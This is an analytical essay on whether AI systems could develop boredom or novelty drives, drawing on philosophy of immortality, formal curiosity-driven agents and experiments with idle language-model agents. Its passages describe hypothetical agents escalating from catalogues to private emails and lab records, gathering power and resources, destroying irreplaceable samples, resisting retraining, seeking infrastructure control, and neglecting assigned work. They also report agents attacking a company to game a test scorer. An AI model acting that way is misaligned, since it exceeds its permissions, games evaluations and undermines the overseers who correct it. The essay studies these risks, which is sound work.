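Many of Williams's critics deny that a person with a fixed character must run out of interests. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and it is hard to imagine her ever finishing. Tanyi and Karlander borrow the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that people develop the tools for understanding new knowledge only as they pursue it. People can't picture complete knowledge, so the thought of reaching it can't discourage them.

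Tanyi and Karlander then distinguish two kinds of curiosity. People with *acquisitive* curiosity actively collect knowledge, while people with *observational* curiosity wait to see what will happen next. They think observational curiosity would serve an immortal better. Someone who lived only to acquire knowledge might change so much with each new subject that she had no stable character, or might become so single-minded that nothing else about her was left. Someone who watched history unfold could keep her other interests.

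Speed reverses much of this advantage. If the world produces an hour's worth of interesting news each day, an AI with a *k* of 100 has another 2,399 hours of thought to fill before the next day's news. Acquisitive curiosity could fill them, since a faster AI can also explore mathematics and simulated worlds faster. Observational curiosity would suit a fast AI only if it slept between events, but it could then follow human history for as long as it continued.

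Tanyi and Karlander admit Williams could reply that a desire may fade without being fulfilled. Someone might know there was always more to learn and no longer care. For people this is an open question about motivation, but for a machine it depends on the reward. A reward for learning progress would stop once the remaining problems were beyond the agent's ability.

### Forgetting, and finding out in advance

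Gorman compares the interests a person could have to a personal library. The world may offer endless pursuits, but each person can take a real interest in only some of them, and someone who wants to like opera may still not like it. An immortal could escape boredom if her library had infinitely many books, or one book with infinitely many pages. Trying to paint one's best painting yet might be an endless book of this kind, because each success sets a new standard to beat.

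She could also reread books she had forgotten. Gorman sees two difficulties. People tend to remember what mattered most to them, so the best pursuits may be the hardest to forget. And someone who took a pill to forget chess, knowing that she had already got everything out of it, might see no point in learning it again. A second pill could erase the knowledge that she had taken the first, but so much forgetting might break the connection between her present and future selves.

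Both difficulties depend heavily on how human memory works. An operator can delete only the records that make chess familiar to an AI, along with the record of the deletion. It may not matter to anybody whether the later AI counts as the same one. But the deletion can cause practical problems for the researcher, because the AI might rediscover a laboratory that it had already rejected for good reasons.

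Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but that nobody can be confident of being one of them, because the relevant traits would show only after a very long life. In an earlier paper, Gorman also argued that nobody has good reason to bet on having these traits. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) questions whether either side has firm grounds for its claims, or whether the debate is even coherent.

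Developers of a fast AI could gather evidence that human philosophers lack. At a *k* of 100, a copy in a closed test environment would experience a century in a year, and its developers could watch whether its interests narrowed, multiplied or ran out. The test would provide little evidence about a copy with different memories or access to the outside world, and no finite test could show what would happen over an infinite life.

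## How a novelty drive could lead to larger interventions in the world

A fast AI quickly uses up the novelty within its reach, and if its drive for novelty persists, it may search more widely. Elpidorou raises this worry in Scientific American, arguing that a confined AI could become dangerous as its demands for engagement outgrew its opportunities.

Elpidorou says it would be foolish to assert that future machines will necessarily be bored, and equally foolish to ignore the possibility.

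Elpidorou starts from the premise that autonomous learners need boredom. They do need some way to stop repeating themselves, but it doesn't have to be a general dislike of monotony. A learner could drop an activity because the value of information has fallen, or because its task offers a better reward for doing something else. Elpidorou's point about confinement is stronger, since boredom made people without sadistic tendencies more aggressive when they had nothing else to do, and a confined AI may have few alternatives.

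The weakest step in Elpidorou's argument is his claim that the AI's demands would grow, which he doesn't support with a model. A faster AI would need more new things per day, but they wouldn't have to be bigger or require more resources. An AI rewarded with a count bonus, for example, could open another unfamiliar folder. A reward for learning progress comes closer to what he describes, because the AI has to find harder problems to keep earning it. But a harder problem may be a theorem rather than an intervention in the world, and as the AI becomes skilled enough to find old puzzles dull, it also becomes better at inventing new ones.

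### A simple model of leaving familiar ground

A toy model can illustrate when the search for novelty would spread. Suppose the *n*th visit to a familiar situation earns the count bonus *b*/√*n*. Something new would earn the full *b*, but reaching it costs *c* in effort, money or risk. An agent that looks only one step ahead leaves familiar ground when

*b*/√*n* < *b* − *c*

If the penalty is 0.5*b*, the new thing is worth a net 0.5*b*. The fourth visit to the familiar thing earns that much and the fifth earns less, so the agent leaves after 4 visits. With a penalty of 0.9*b* it leaves after 100 visits, and with 0.99*b* after 10,000. If the penalty is *b* or more, it never leaves.

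An agent like this seeks the most easily available novelty first. The AI waiting for its researcher might start with public catalogues, move on to her old emails once the catalogues became familiar, and finally try to get into a laboratory's private records. An observer would see increasingly intrusive behaviour, even though the AI's drive for novelty had stayed the same.

The cost the AI will accept by morning depends on what it has nearby. If each visit takes a minute of thought, an AI with a speed-up factor of 100 has time for 48,000 visits in eight hours. If it has only one unchanging screen to look at, by morning it will accept any cost up to about 0.995*b*. If it has 10,000 folders and divides its visits evenly, it will have opened each one about five times and will still refuse any cost above about 0.55*b*. With a steady supply of new documents that cost nothing to open, it would have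 no reason to leave. The model therefore supports Elpidorou's advice to entertain a confined AI, but not his claim that the AI's demands must grow.

Other values can also stop the search from spreading. If checking its work earns the AI a steady 0.2*b* per step, it will not stop checking to get something new when doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.8*b*. A penalty of 2*b* for opening an account without permission would keep it from opening one just to get a single new document.

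### Why resources and irreversible acts can become attractive

An agent that plans ahead may accept a penalty far larger than *b* to reach one new thing, because that thing can lead to many others. Suppose the AI values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the previous step's. An endless supply of new documents that earns it *b* per step is then worth 100*b*. If its present surroundings earn it at most 0.1*b* per step, staying is worth no more than 10*b*, so it would accept a penalty of about 90*b* for access to the documents. The penalty of 2*b* that prevented it from snooping for one document would no longer stop it.

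Money, computers and permissions are attractive to such an agent because each makes many later discoveries easier. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a related danger in reinforcement learning with any kind of reward, which is that an agent has an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in how it gets its reward. A novelty drive would add an incentive to gain power in order to reach new things.

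Irreversible acts can become attractive because a cautious agent leaves them until last. Suppose the AI has a unique chemical sample and can either measure it or heat it until it decomposes. After hundreds of measurements, another one earns very little novelty bonus, but heating the sample still earns the full bonus because the AI has never seen it decompose. An agent that planned ahead would subtract the value of what it could still learn from the intact sample, but the measurements would be so familiar by then that this loss would seem small, even if a researcher still needed the sample.

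A larger intervention does not necessarily produce more novelty. Flooding a warehouse full of unread records might give the agent a few new things to see, while reading the records would give it thousands. The flood would also destroy the records, leaving the agent with less to discover.

Some reward formulas favour large changes. Suppose an agent is rewarded for squared prediction error and expects a panel of 200 lights to stay dark. If one light comes on, the error is 1, and if they all come on, it is 200. The agent would prefer the larger change until it learned to predict it. A count bonus can have a similar effect if the agent sorts situations into coarse categories, because a small change may leave it in a category it already knows. The designer could reduce this bias by capping the reward for surprise or using finer categories.

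### Agents that have to try everything

An *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually performs as well as possible from its current position, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if such an agent keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it will almost certainly do so.

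Suppose the agent has pressed a button 50 times without any benefit and decides never to press it again. Its observations so far are consistent with a world in which the 51st press brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed again would fail in that world, which would break the guarantee, so it has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies after every later failure. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

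The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it permanently loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost much of its ability to act. For example, an autopilot with no way to crash its plane would have little control over it. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world keeps reward close to its maximum forever. Earlier designs for asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

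The theorem also covers events other than the agent's destruction. Any event that the agent keeps having a recognisable chance to cause, such as a chemical leak, will eventually happen. Such an agent doesn't prefer large interventions to small ones, but it would eventually make large ones too. Cohen and colleagues describe the resulting destruction as accidental. Their result puts no limit on how long the destruction might take, and no practical AI system has the guarantee that makes it unavoidable. However, a faster AI could reach that point sooner if thinking was the slow part.

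People don't explore like this. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent that treats exploration as a means to reward can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent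 stops exploring.

An AI that isn't bored can still do harm to get information it wants for another goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the test's automated scorer so that they could pass.

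Cohen and colleagues also propose a safer way to explore. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a trusted mentor when it expects to learn a lot, and otherwise does whatever it currently predicts will bring the most reward. The probability that it hands over control falls towards zero as it has less left to learn. Eventually it does at least as well as the mentor.

The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells containing reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps. It can still make a fatal mistake when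 it acts on its own beliefs, and it needs a mentor who avoids the dangers that matter. The researcher's AI could ask her before trying anything new, but if it ran 100 times faster than her, it would often wait a long time for her answer.

### Agents that only want to know

Inq was one of the agents that fell into the traps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes it as an agent that gets distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness, since it is more inclined to explore when it expects to learn more. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* removes the outside reward altogether, leaving the agent with the single goal of exploring its world completely.

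An AI that could set its own reward might neglect other things, as rats do when they can stimulate their own reward circuits. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked through manipulation. Ring and Orseau illustrate this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. An agent that learns from rewards would use the box to set its reward permanently to the maximum. An agent that wants to predict correctly would feed itself predictable observations and stop looking at the world. A knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

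Ring and Orseau then suppose that the world can change the agent's code. The knowledge-seeker now has a reason to protect its code, because it needs to stay intelligent to learn. It also has a reason to explore, because it would learn very little by hiding somewhere safe. Ring and Orseau conclude, from informal arguments rather than full proofs, that such an agent may be the best choice for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended. But an agent can behave as intended and still harm people. If it protected its code from all changes, it would have a reason to resist an operator who wanted to retrain it. It would also have a reason to investigate everything in the world, including things people wanted it to leave alone.

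Orseau's original agent seeks observations with high entropy, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, so it has the noisy-TV problem. In a demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents of this type started next to a tile that produced random signals. They watched it incessantly and never explored. A third agent, which sought information gain, ignored the tile. Solving the noisy-TV problem may therefore make larger interventions more likely. The first two agents were useless but stayed where they were, while the third had a reason to go elsewhere because it could tell noise from information.

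*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an agent seeking information gain also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it could learn little more once trapped. This is consistent with the theorem about agents that try everything, which applies only to agents guaranteed to earn near-optimal reward. But Inq, which explores by seeking information, still fell into traps in the grid. It initially assigned each cell equal probabilities of holding a trap and being empty, and it planned only six steps ahead, so it probably gave little weight to the later learning that a trap would prevent.

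An agent that wants to keep learning can have reason to protect irreplaceable things as well as itself. If it is patient, it would hesitate to burn an unread archive, because it would lose everything the archive could teach it. Once it had read the archive, this reason would disappear. The reason to preserve things is also weaker if the agent counts information only up to a fixed final step, as the agents in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* do. Near that step, the agent would lose little future learning by running an irreversible experiment.

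### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

These agents can all learn without changing their surroundings much. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, studied a drive that does lead to construction. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent could influence what it later senses. In a world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent that could reach 64 positions, for example, would have an empowerment of 6 bits.

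Salge and colleagues put simulated agents in a small world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. At every turn, for each possible action, an agent tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions in an exact model of the world and counted the positions it could reach. It then took the action that left it with the most reachable positions. The agents had no other goal, but after 1,000 turns, agents that could climb had typically dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. Flying agents had removed and destroyed blocks in their way. Agents that could neither climb nor fly usually left the ground intact, because if they dug down they couldn't get back up.

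In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. Nobody had programmed it to build a bridge, but each step gave it more options than the alternatives. When the researchers let lava spread across the ground, agents survived by building islands, tunnels or dams. Dying carried no explicit penalty, but it would have left an agent with no options, so none died in about 50 trials.

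These results show that an agent can make lasting changes to its surroundings without wanting any particular outcome. They are not evidence that a novelty drive would do the same, because the agents already had a perfect model of their world and nothing left to learn. Salge and colleagues contrast empowerment with drives based on learning for this reason. But an agent looking for novelty would often benefit from more options. The researcher's AI could reach more new things if it had more accounts or equipment, so it might acquire accounts and equipment even without a drive for empowerment.

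The experiments also show that an agent can preserve its own options while reducing those of others. The agents that couldn't climb avoided digging because they couldn't reverse it, but the flying agents freely destroyed blocks that others could have used to build stairs. The rebuilt worlds generally gave the builder more options than they gave agents with different bodies. The changes also levelled off. In a typical run, the climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the agent then mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. However, the world was only eight blocks high, and the agent might have kept building for longer in a larger one.

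### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk drew a much more hopeful conclusion about curiosity when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. The argument has some merit, because people keep producing new things, and an agent that killed them would permanently lose that supply. A patient information-seeker would count that as a loss, as it would the burning of an unread archive.

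One reply is that an interest in people does not imply concern for their welfare. A biologist who finds fruit flies fascinating may breed them in bottles and expose them to poisons. An AI that wanted to understand people could likewise learn a great deal from how they respond to famines or epidemics, and if these were rare, it would have a reason to cause them. It could preserve people as a source of information while controlling almost everything about their lives.

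Even human survival isn't certain. The AI might need only a small population to study, or it might learn enough to simulate people and find that simulations use fewer resources. Musk's argument would protect people only if the AI found them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same land and energy, not merely more interesting than empty space.

The argument that a novelty-seeking AI would protect people because they are interesting is even weaker if the AI is fast, because people would supply only a small part of its novelty. A patient AI could treat that part as irreplaceable, but an impatient one might prefer a one-off experiment on people to waiting for them to do something new.

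## How a novelty drive could settle on distractions, and whether they are harmless

An AI that wants something new can find it outside the researcher's email by inventing mathematical puzzles, playing games against itself, writing stories, running simulated worlds or printing random numbers. It needs nobody's permission or reply for any of these, and it gets through them faster when it thinks faster. Whether they would satisfy it depends on the resources they use and on what it counts as new.

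### Making novelty instead of looking for it

In the threshold model, something new outside is worth *b* − *c*, its count bonus minus the cost of reaching it. Suppose the agent can also invent something new at a cost of *m*. It will invent rather than go outside when

*b* − *m* > *b* − *c*

which is true whenever inventing is cheaper than intervening. If a new puzzle costs the waiting AI 0.1*b* and getting into the researcher's old emails costs 0.5*b*, the puzzle is worth a net 0.9*b* and an email only 0.5*b*, so the AI makes puzzles. It would still prefer a public catalogue that cost 0.02*b* to open.

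This assumes that every puzzle counts as fully new. If all puzzles count as one activity, the *n*th is worth only *b*/√*n*, and the third is worth less than an email. With a thousand kinds of puzzle, the AI would turn to the emails after solving two of each kind. If each puzzle takes a minute of thought and the AI thinks 100 times faster than a human, this takes 20 minutes of real time. A long list of pastimes therefore won't occupy a fast AI overnight unless they keep counting as new.

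Suppose an agent plans ahead and values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the last. If endless free documents are worth 100*b* to it and endless puzzles are worth 90*b*, it would accept a penalty of up to 10*b* for access to the documents. In dull surroundings, it would accept up to about 90*b*. The puzzles reduce the temptation a great deal, but the 2*b* penalty for opening an account without permission would still be too small to stop the agent.

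The result changes if the documents arrive slowly. If people wrote only one new document for every 100 steps of the AI's thought, the AI would make puzzles in between, and access to the documents would be worth only about 0.16*b* to it. Speed therefore makes distraction more attractive than waiting for news from people. It doesn't make distraction more attractive than reading an existing archive, because a fast AI can read the archive as quickly as it makes puzzles.

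### What counts as the same

Random numbers are probably the easiest novelty for an AI to produce, and they alone would satisfy a crude enough drive, as the noisy-TV problem shows. In the 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered what a better drive would count as new. His main example is a level of the video game Super Mario Brothers. If the pixels were a slightly different colour each time, people would still be replaying the same level and would still find it boring.

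A novelty drive that treats only exact matches as familiar would count a game as new if a single pixel changed colour. An ordinary screen can show a pixel in about 16.8 million colours, so changing one pixel would produce that many new games. If the AI thought about each for a minute, they would occupy it for almost 32 years of subjective time, or about four months of real time if it ran 100 times faster than a human.

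Yudkowsky does not think all repetition should count as boring. Breathing and switching transistors are so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Thinking is also repetitive in a sense, but it allows an immense range of specific thoughts and is part of who a person is. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game until it can watch its own program run. It then sees the same routine evaluate positions again and again, and all its games start to look alike.

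Yudkowsky argues that novelty should matter at the level in between, where an activity can teach something that earlier insights don't already cover. Recolouring a game level teaches the player nothing, but a new kind of game might. This is close to a reward for learning progress, with exemptions for activities that should never become boring. Leaving out those exemptions could cause trouble. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who gets bored with changing beliefs to fit the evidence and decides to believe whatever an internet forum says. An AI with the same defect might get bored with checking its results or following the researcher's instructions.

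Some of the essay's readers doubted that people want this much novelty. One pointed out that many people happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, or go bowling, without expecting to learn anything. Another thought the exemptions were unnecessary, because people don't get bored with things they do only as a means to something else, or without noticing. On that view, a driver is thinking about where she is going, so she doesn't get bored with changing gear.

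Yudkowsky accepts that human boredom probably works more crudely than his ideal, responding to cues such as how predictable or effortful a sensation is. The Swiss experiment supports this, since people in it kept clicking through random pictures. An AI with the drive Yudkowsky recommends would lose interest in such pictures, because it would need something it could learn from, such as mathematics. It would also become harder to keep occupied as it learned more.

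### Agents that can falsify what they see

Ring and Orseau imagined the extreme case of self-made experience, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

The first agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using one. If it tries the box, it can expect a reward of at least *p*. If it doesn't, it can expect at most 1 − *p*(1 − *r*), since a world without a box might pay the maximum. It will therefore use the box by the time

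*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. With an average of 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain.

The second agent has a goal whose value halves with each extra step it takes to reach. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box could fake the right observations in three, a 1 in 128 chance of the box working is enough to make it worthwhile. The third agent, which tries to predict its observations correctly, would use the box too. Both agents stop observing the real world, because they have to replace what they see. The reward-learner needs to fake only its reward, so it can still observe everything else.

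The fourth agent seeks knowledge by ruling out possible worlds. When it sees what it has just told the box to show, it can confirm that the box works, but it can't learn which of the many worlds with a box it lives in. To learn that, it has to look past the box. The argument covers only an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its world works, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly.

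*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the argument also depends on the box being unable to generate truly random observations. With a source of real randomness, the box would be like a television with a remote control, and an agent that seeks unpredictable observations could watch it for ever. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that a knowledge-seeker is too specialised to solve the problem for AI systems built for other purposes.

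Most of the novelty rewards that programmers use would fail this test. An agent with a count bonus could have the box show it something new at every step, and one rewarded for prediction error could ask for noise. An agent rewarded for information gain would ignore both.

Even that agent might turn away from the world, for a reason that Ring and Orseau's analysis leaves out. Their agents can have unlimited computing power, so they have nothing to learn from solving a mathematical problem. A real AI can write down a problem without knowing the answer and learn something by working it out, so it could spend a whole night on number theory even if its curiosity were working as intended.

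### What current models do with nothing to do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview describes tests in which a user repeatedly sent the word "hi". For about seven turns the model remarked on the pattern. It then chose a format, such as fun facts, newsletters or a story, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. In one conversation, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" went on a quest against a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi". In one-off tests of earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 threatened to stop responding and then answered only "[No response]", while Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number.

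A chatbot could produce these stories without any internal signal of monotony, even though they look very much like a bored mind entertaining itself. It has to reply to every message, and it has no empty time between messages to fill. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which a joke or a story is a natural answer to a fortieth "hi". The stories often touched on loneliness, but so does much of the fiction that a model learns from.

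A year earlier, Anthropic had connected pairs of Claude Opus 4 models and told them, in various wordings, that they were free to do as they liked. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the models nearly always began by discussing consciousness, moved on to thanking each other, and usually ended in spiritual phrases, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. An agent with a working novelty drive should have lost interest long before then. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns and typically never reached that state, so the repetition may be partly because they had to continue.

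In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss a possible cause. Training may leave a model with a slight tendency to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted, which two copies then amplify by responding to each other. This doesn't easily explain why the excitement later gave way to calm and silence, and Fish says the causes remain very uncertain. Repetition also occurs without Claude's spiritual themes. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, though a limit of 50 tokens per reply may have affected the pattern.

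Anthropic ran the same kind of test on later models. The bliss state appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. More than half of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji, while 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. The model that could keep a story going for 100 turns with a user who said only "hi" couldn't keep a project going with a copy of itself, which suggests that the setting matters more than any general drive for novelty.

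Agents with tools and a memory have produced more varied results. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each for ten cycles, with a prompt saying they could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs the agents produced projects, including a search algorithm inspired by ants. In four they experimented on their own behaviour, and in seven they turned to philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities, but the prompt described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, and its tools let it do little except store notes and write to the operator. Szeider thinks patterns in the training data are the most plausible explanation for this behaviour.

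*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that set itself tasks such as writing a calculator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. It sometimes forgot to record a finished task and then set itself the same one again. A count bonus with a faulty memory would produce this behavior, but so would a model that kept suggesting typical programming exercises.

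*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the richest examples of agents entertaining themselves. In the study, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Everything except the agents' notes reset every hour. The agents built towers, went bowling with the rock and made up rules for themselves. One drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and deliberately chose a different subject each time, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop.

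This is hard to interpret mainly because a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. An agent that keeps notes and has read that description may vary its drawings because an easily bored character would. Cloos and colleagues ran only five Claude agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, a small sample for judging how much of the behavior came from the model itself.

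Without such a description, agents can be passive. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records containing problems to solve, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended, for example "Do what you want." Agents read the records in about 97 per cent of these runs, but in 80 per cent they wrote no file and continued until they reached the turn or time limit. Across all 2,400 runs, including those with an explicit task, agents spent 27 per cent of their turns re-reading files. An agent with a count bonus would have opened something else or written something new.

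The agents could not ask a user questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction, so some of the idleness was waiting. The records also changed only when the agent changed them, and several of the models were small. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong novelty drive common to all language models.

Two further results suggest that training and context explain much of this behaviour. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers asked a model trained only on household tasks to explore a simulated bedroom for up to 50 steps. It stopped after one look without opening a drawer. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the description of a task with "xxxx" but kept the record of earlier actions. Some models noted that the task was missing and carried on anyway. This could look like self-direction,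 but the agent may only be continuing a pattern.

To show a general novelty drive, researchers would have to find a model that gave up something it would otherwise choose, just for variety, in many settings and without a prompt about curiosity. They could also look for an internal signal that rose with monotony and fell after a change. None of these studies did either. Even such a signal would establish boredom only in the functional sense, not whether the model felt anything.

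### Neglected work

A distraction that harms nobody directly can still cause harm if the AI has something else to do. Suppose checking its work earns the AI 0.2*b* per step and a new puzzle earns a net 0.9*b*. If puzzles always count as new, they never lose their value, so the AI would never return to work. The designer could give the novelty reward only when no task is waiting. This would be harder for a job like watching an experiment that might overheat, because most of that job is waiting.

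Claude Opus 4 sometimes drifted away from assigned work. In automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, it entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations. Some of those tasks were harmful, so abandoning them was an improvement. In one test, the model went from discussing hidden criminal networks to writing about a "gateless gate". But an operator can't count on a distraction to interrupt only harmful tasks.

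Kozachek and Srivastava point out that when an agent does nothing, a staff member has to notice. This problem is worse with a fast AI, which can lose weeks of subjective time before anyone looks. The loss may be small if the work would have taken it only minutes, but a missed alarm is just as serious however fast the AI could have responded.

Some distractions prove useful later. Cloos and colleagues let the agents spend 30 hours on the island, then gave them an hour to put as many objects as possible on its highest point. The agents placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. But some had written down false beliefs, and one built taller towers after the researchers deleted its mistaken note that it should throw blocks into place. The researchers recommend letting agents play in closed, monitored worlds, since a factory robot or a car on the road shouldn't improvise.

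### More computing power

An AI's amusements need more and more computing power mainly if its drive pushes it toward ever harder problems, as a reward for learning progress does. If the AI solves logic puzzles by checking every combination, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work. A puzzle with 20 choices has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A better method might avoid most of that work, but an AI that had run out of better methods would have a reason to want more computers. The Mario Kart enthusiast among Yudkowsky's readers likewise complained that people who need ever more complex fun will use far more energy than people who are happy to repeat the same fun.

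Faster hardware isn't necessarily attractive to the AI. If it discounts rewards by the step and expects to run indefinitely, it gains nothing when the same steps take less clock time. But if it expects its operator to shut it down on Friday, a faster computer lets it fit in more puzzles before then.

An AI absorbed in its amusements may also want to protect them. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-learner with a delusion box, in a world that can alter its code, behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already has the maximum reward, so only a change to its code could make it worse off. A goal-seeker might first look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that an agent might need to control all existing infrastructure to be sure of keeping control of its reward.

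That would make a distraction lead to the largest intervention of all, but only if the agent cares about the distant future. If the AI discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent of its value. At a minute of thought per step and a speed-up factor of 100, those 1,000 steps take ten minutes of real time. Such an AI would have almost no reason to spend weeks securing a power station, while a patient AI would have a much stronger reason, even if it only wanted to be left alone with its puzzles.

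### Simulations that might contain minds

Unlike puzzles, stories and simulated worlds might contain minds that could suffer, if an AI simulated the people in them in enough detail. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. If an AI ran a village of 1,000 simulated people at 100 times normal speed for one eight-hour night, they would live through a combined total of about 91 years, even if the AI sent no messages to the outside world.

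A novelty drive could make this worse, because a simulation in which everyone is content soon becomes familiar. Famines, wars and betrayals would provide something different, just as unpleasant pictures did for bored students. The AI might also delete each simulated village that no longer offered anything new and start another.

Nobody knows how detailed a simulation would have to be before its characters mattered morally. The animals of Hi-topia exist only as a few lines of text, which is very far from a simulated brain. But Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally, and judging a character that a more capable AI had modelled in detail would be at least as hard. A designer who wanted an AI to amuse itself overnight could avoid the question by giving it theorems or blocks to play with instead of simulated people.

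## Whether a capable AI would keep the drive

An AI with no novelty drive would not widen its search for new things or become absorbed in puzzles, and several writers expect capable AI systems to do without one. They disagree about whether an AI needs the drive to learn, whether training would produce it anyway, and whether an AI that wanted novelty for its own sake would ever remove that desire. Needing the drive and keeping it are separate matters, because an AI might need it early and drop it later, or keep it without ever needing it.

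In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI with difficult goals must notice what surprises it and investigate until it understands, but that it need not value investigation as an end in itself. He compares this to survival. A robot sent for coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid trucks. It can avoid them because being wrecked would stop it from fetching the coffee.

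### Whether learning requires the drive

In a discussion of her essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Jessica Taylor made a point similar to Elpidorou's claim that learners need boredom. She regards boredom as a means to other things, because the exploring it prompts helps people find useful work, show what they can do and make friends. She doesn't worry that an AI that was otherwise like a human but couldn't get bored would take over, because she thinks it would be ineffective at anything open-ended.

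Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases much of his work on the brain, replied that he thought nearly the opposite. If a designer wanted a human-like AI to be as capable as possible, Byrnes would expect them to build in boredom for its "childhood" and then let it fade to zero. By then the AI would have learned ways of managing its own thinking that do the same job more flexibly. For example, boredom might make an AI abandon both a proof that was going nowhere and a long, dull calculation that was about to succeed. An AI that checked whether its recent attempts had narrowed the problem could drop the proof and finish the calculation.

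Taylor accepted much of this, answering that instincts like curiosity help most early in life and that learned goals can later replace them. Her original claim then holds only for an AI that lacks boredom and has learned nothing in its place. Byrnes lists an innate drive for curiosity among the things that are "plausibly essential for general intelligence" in *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI.

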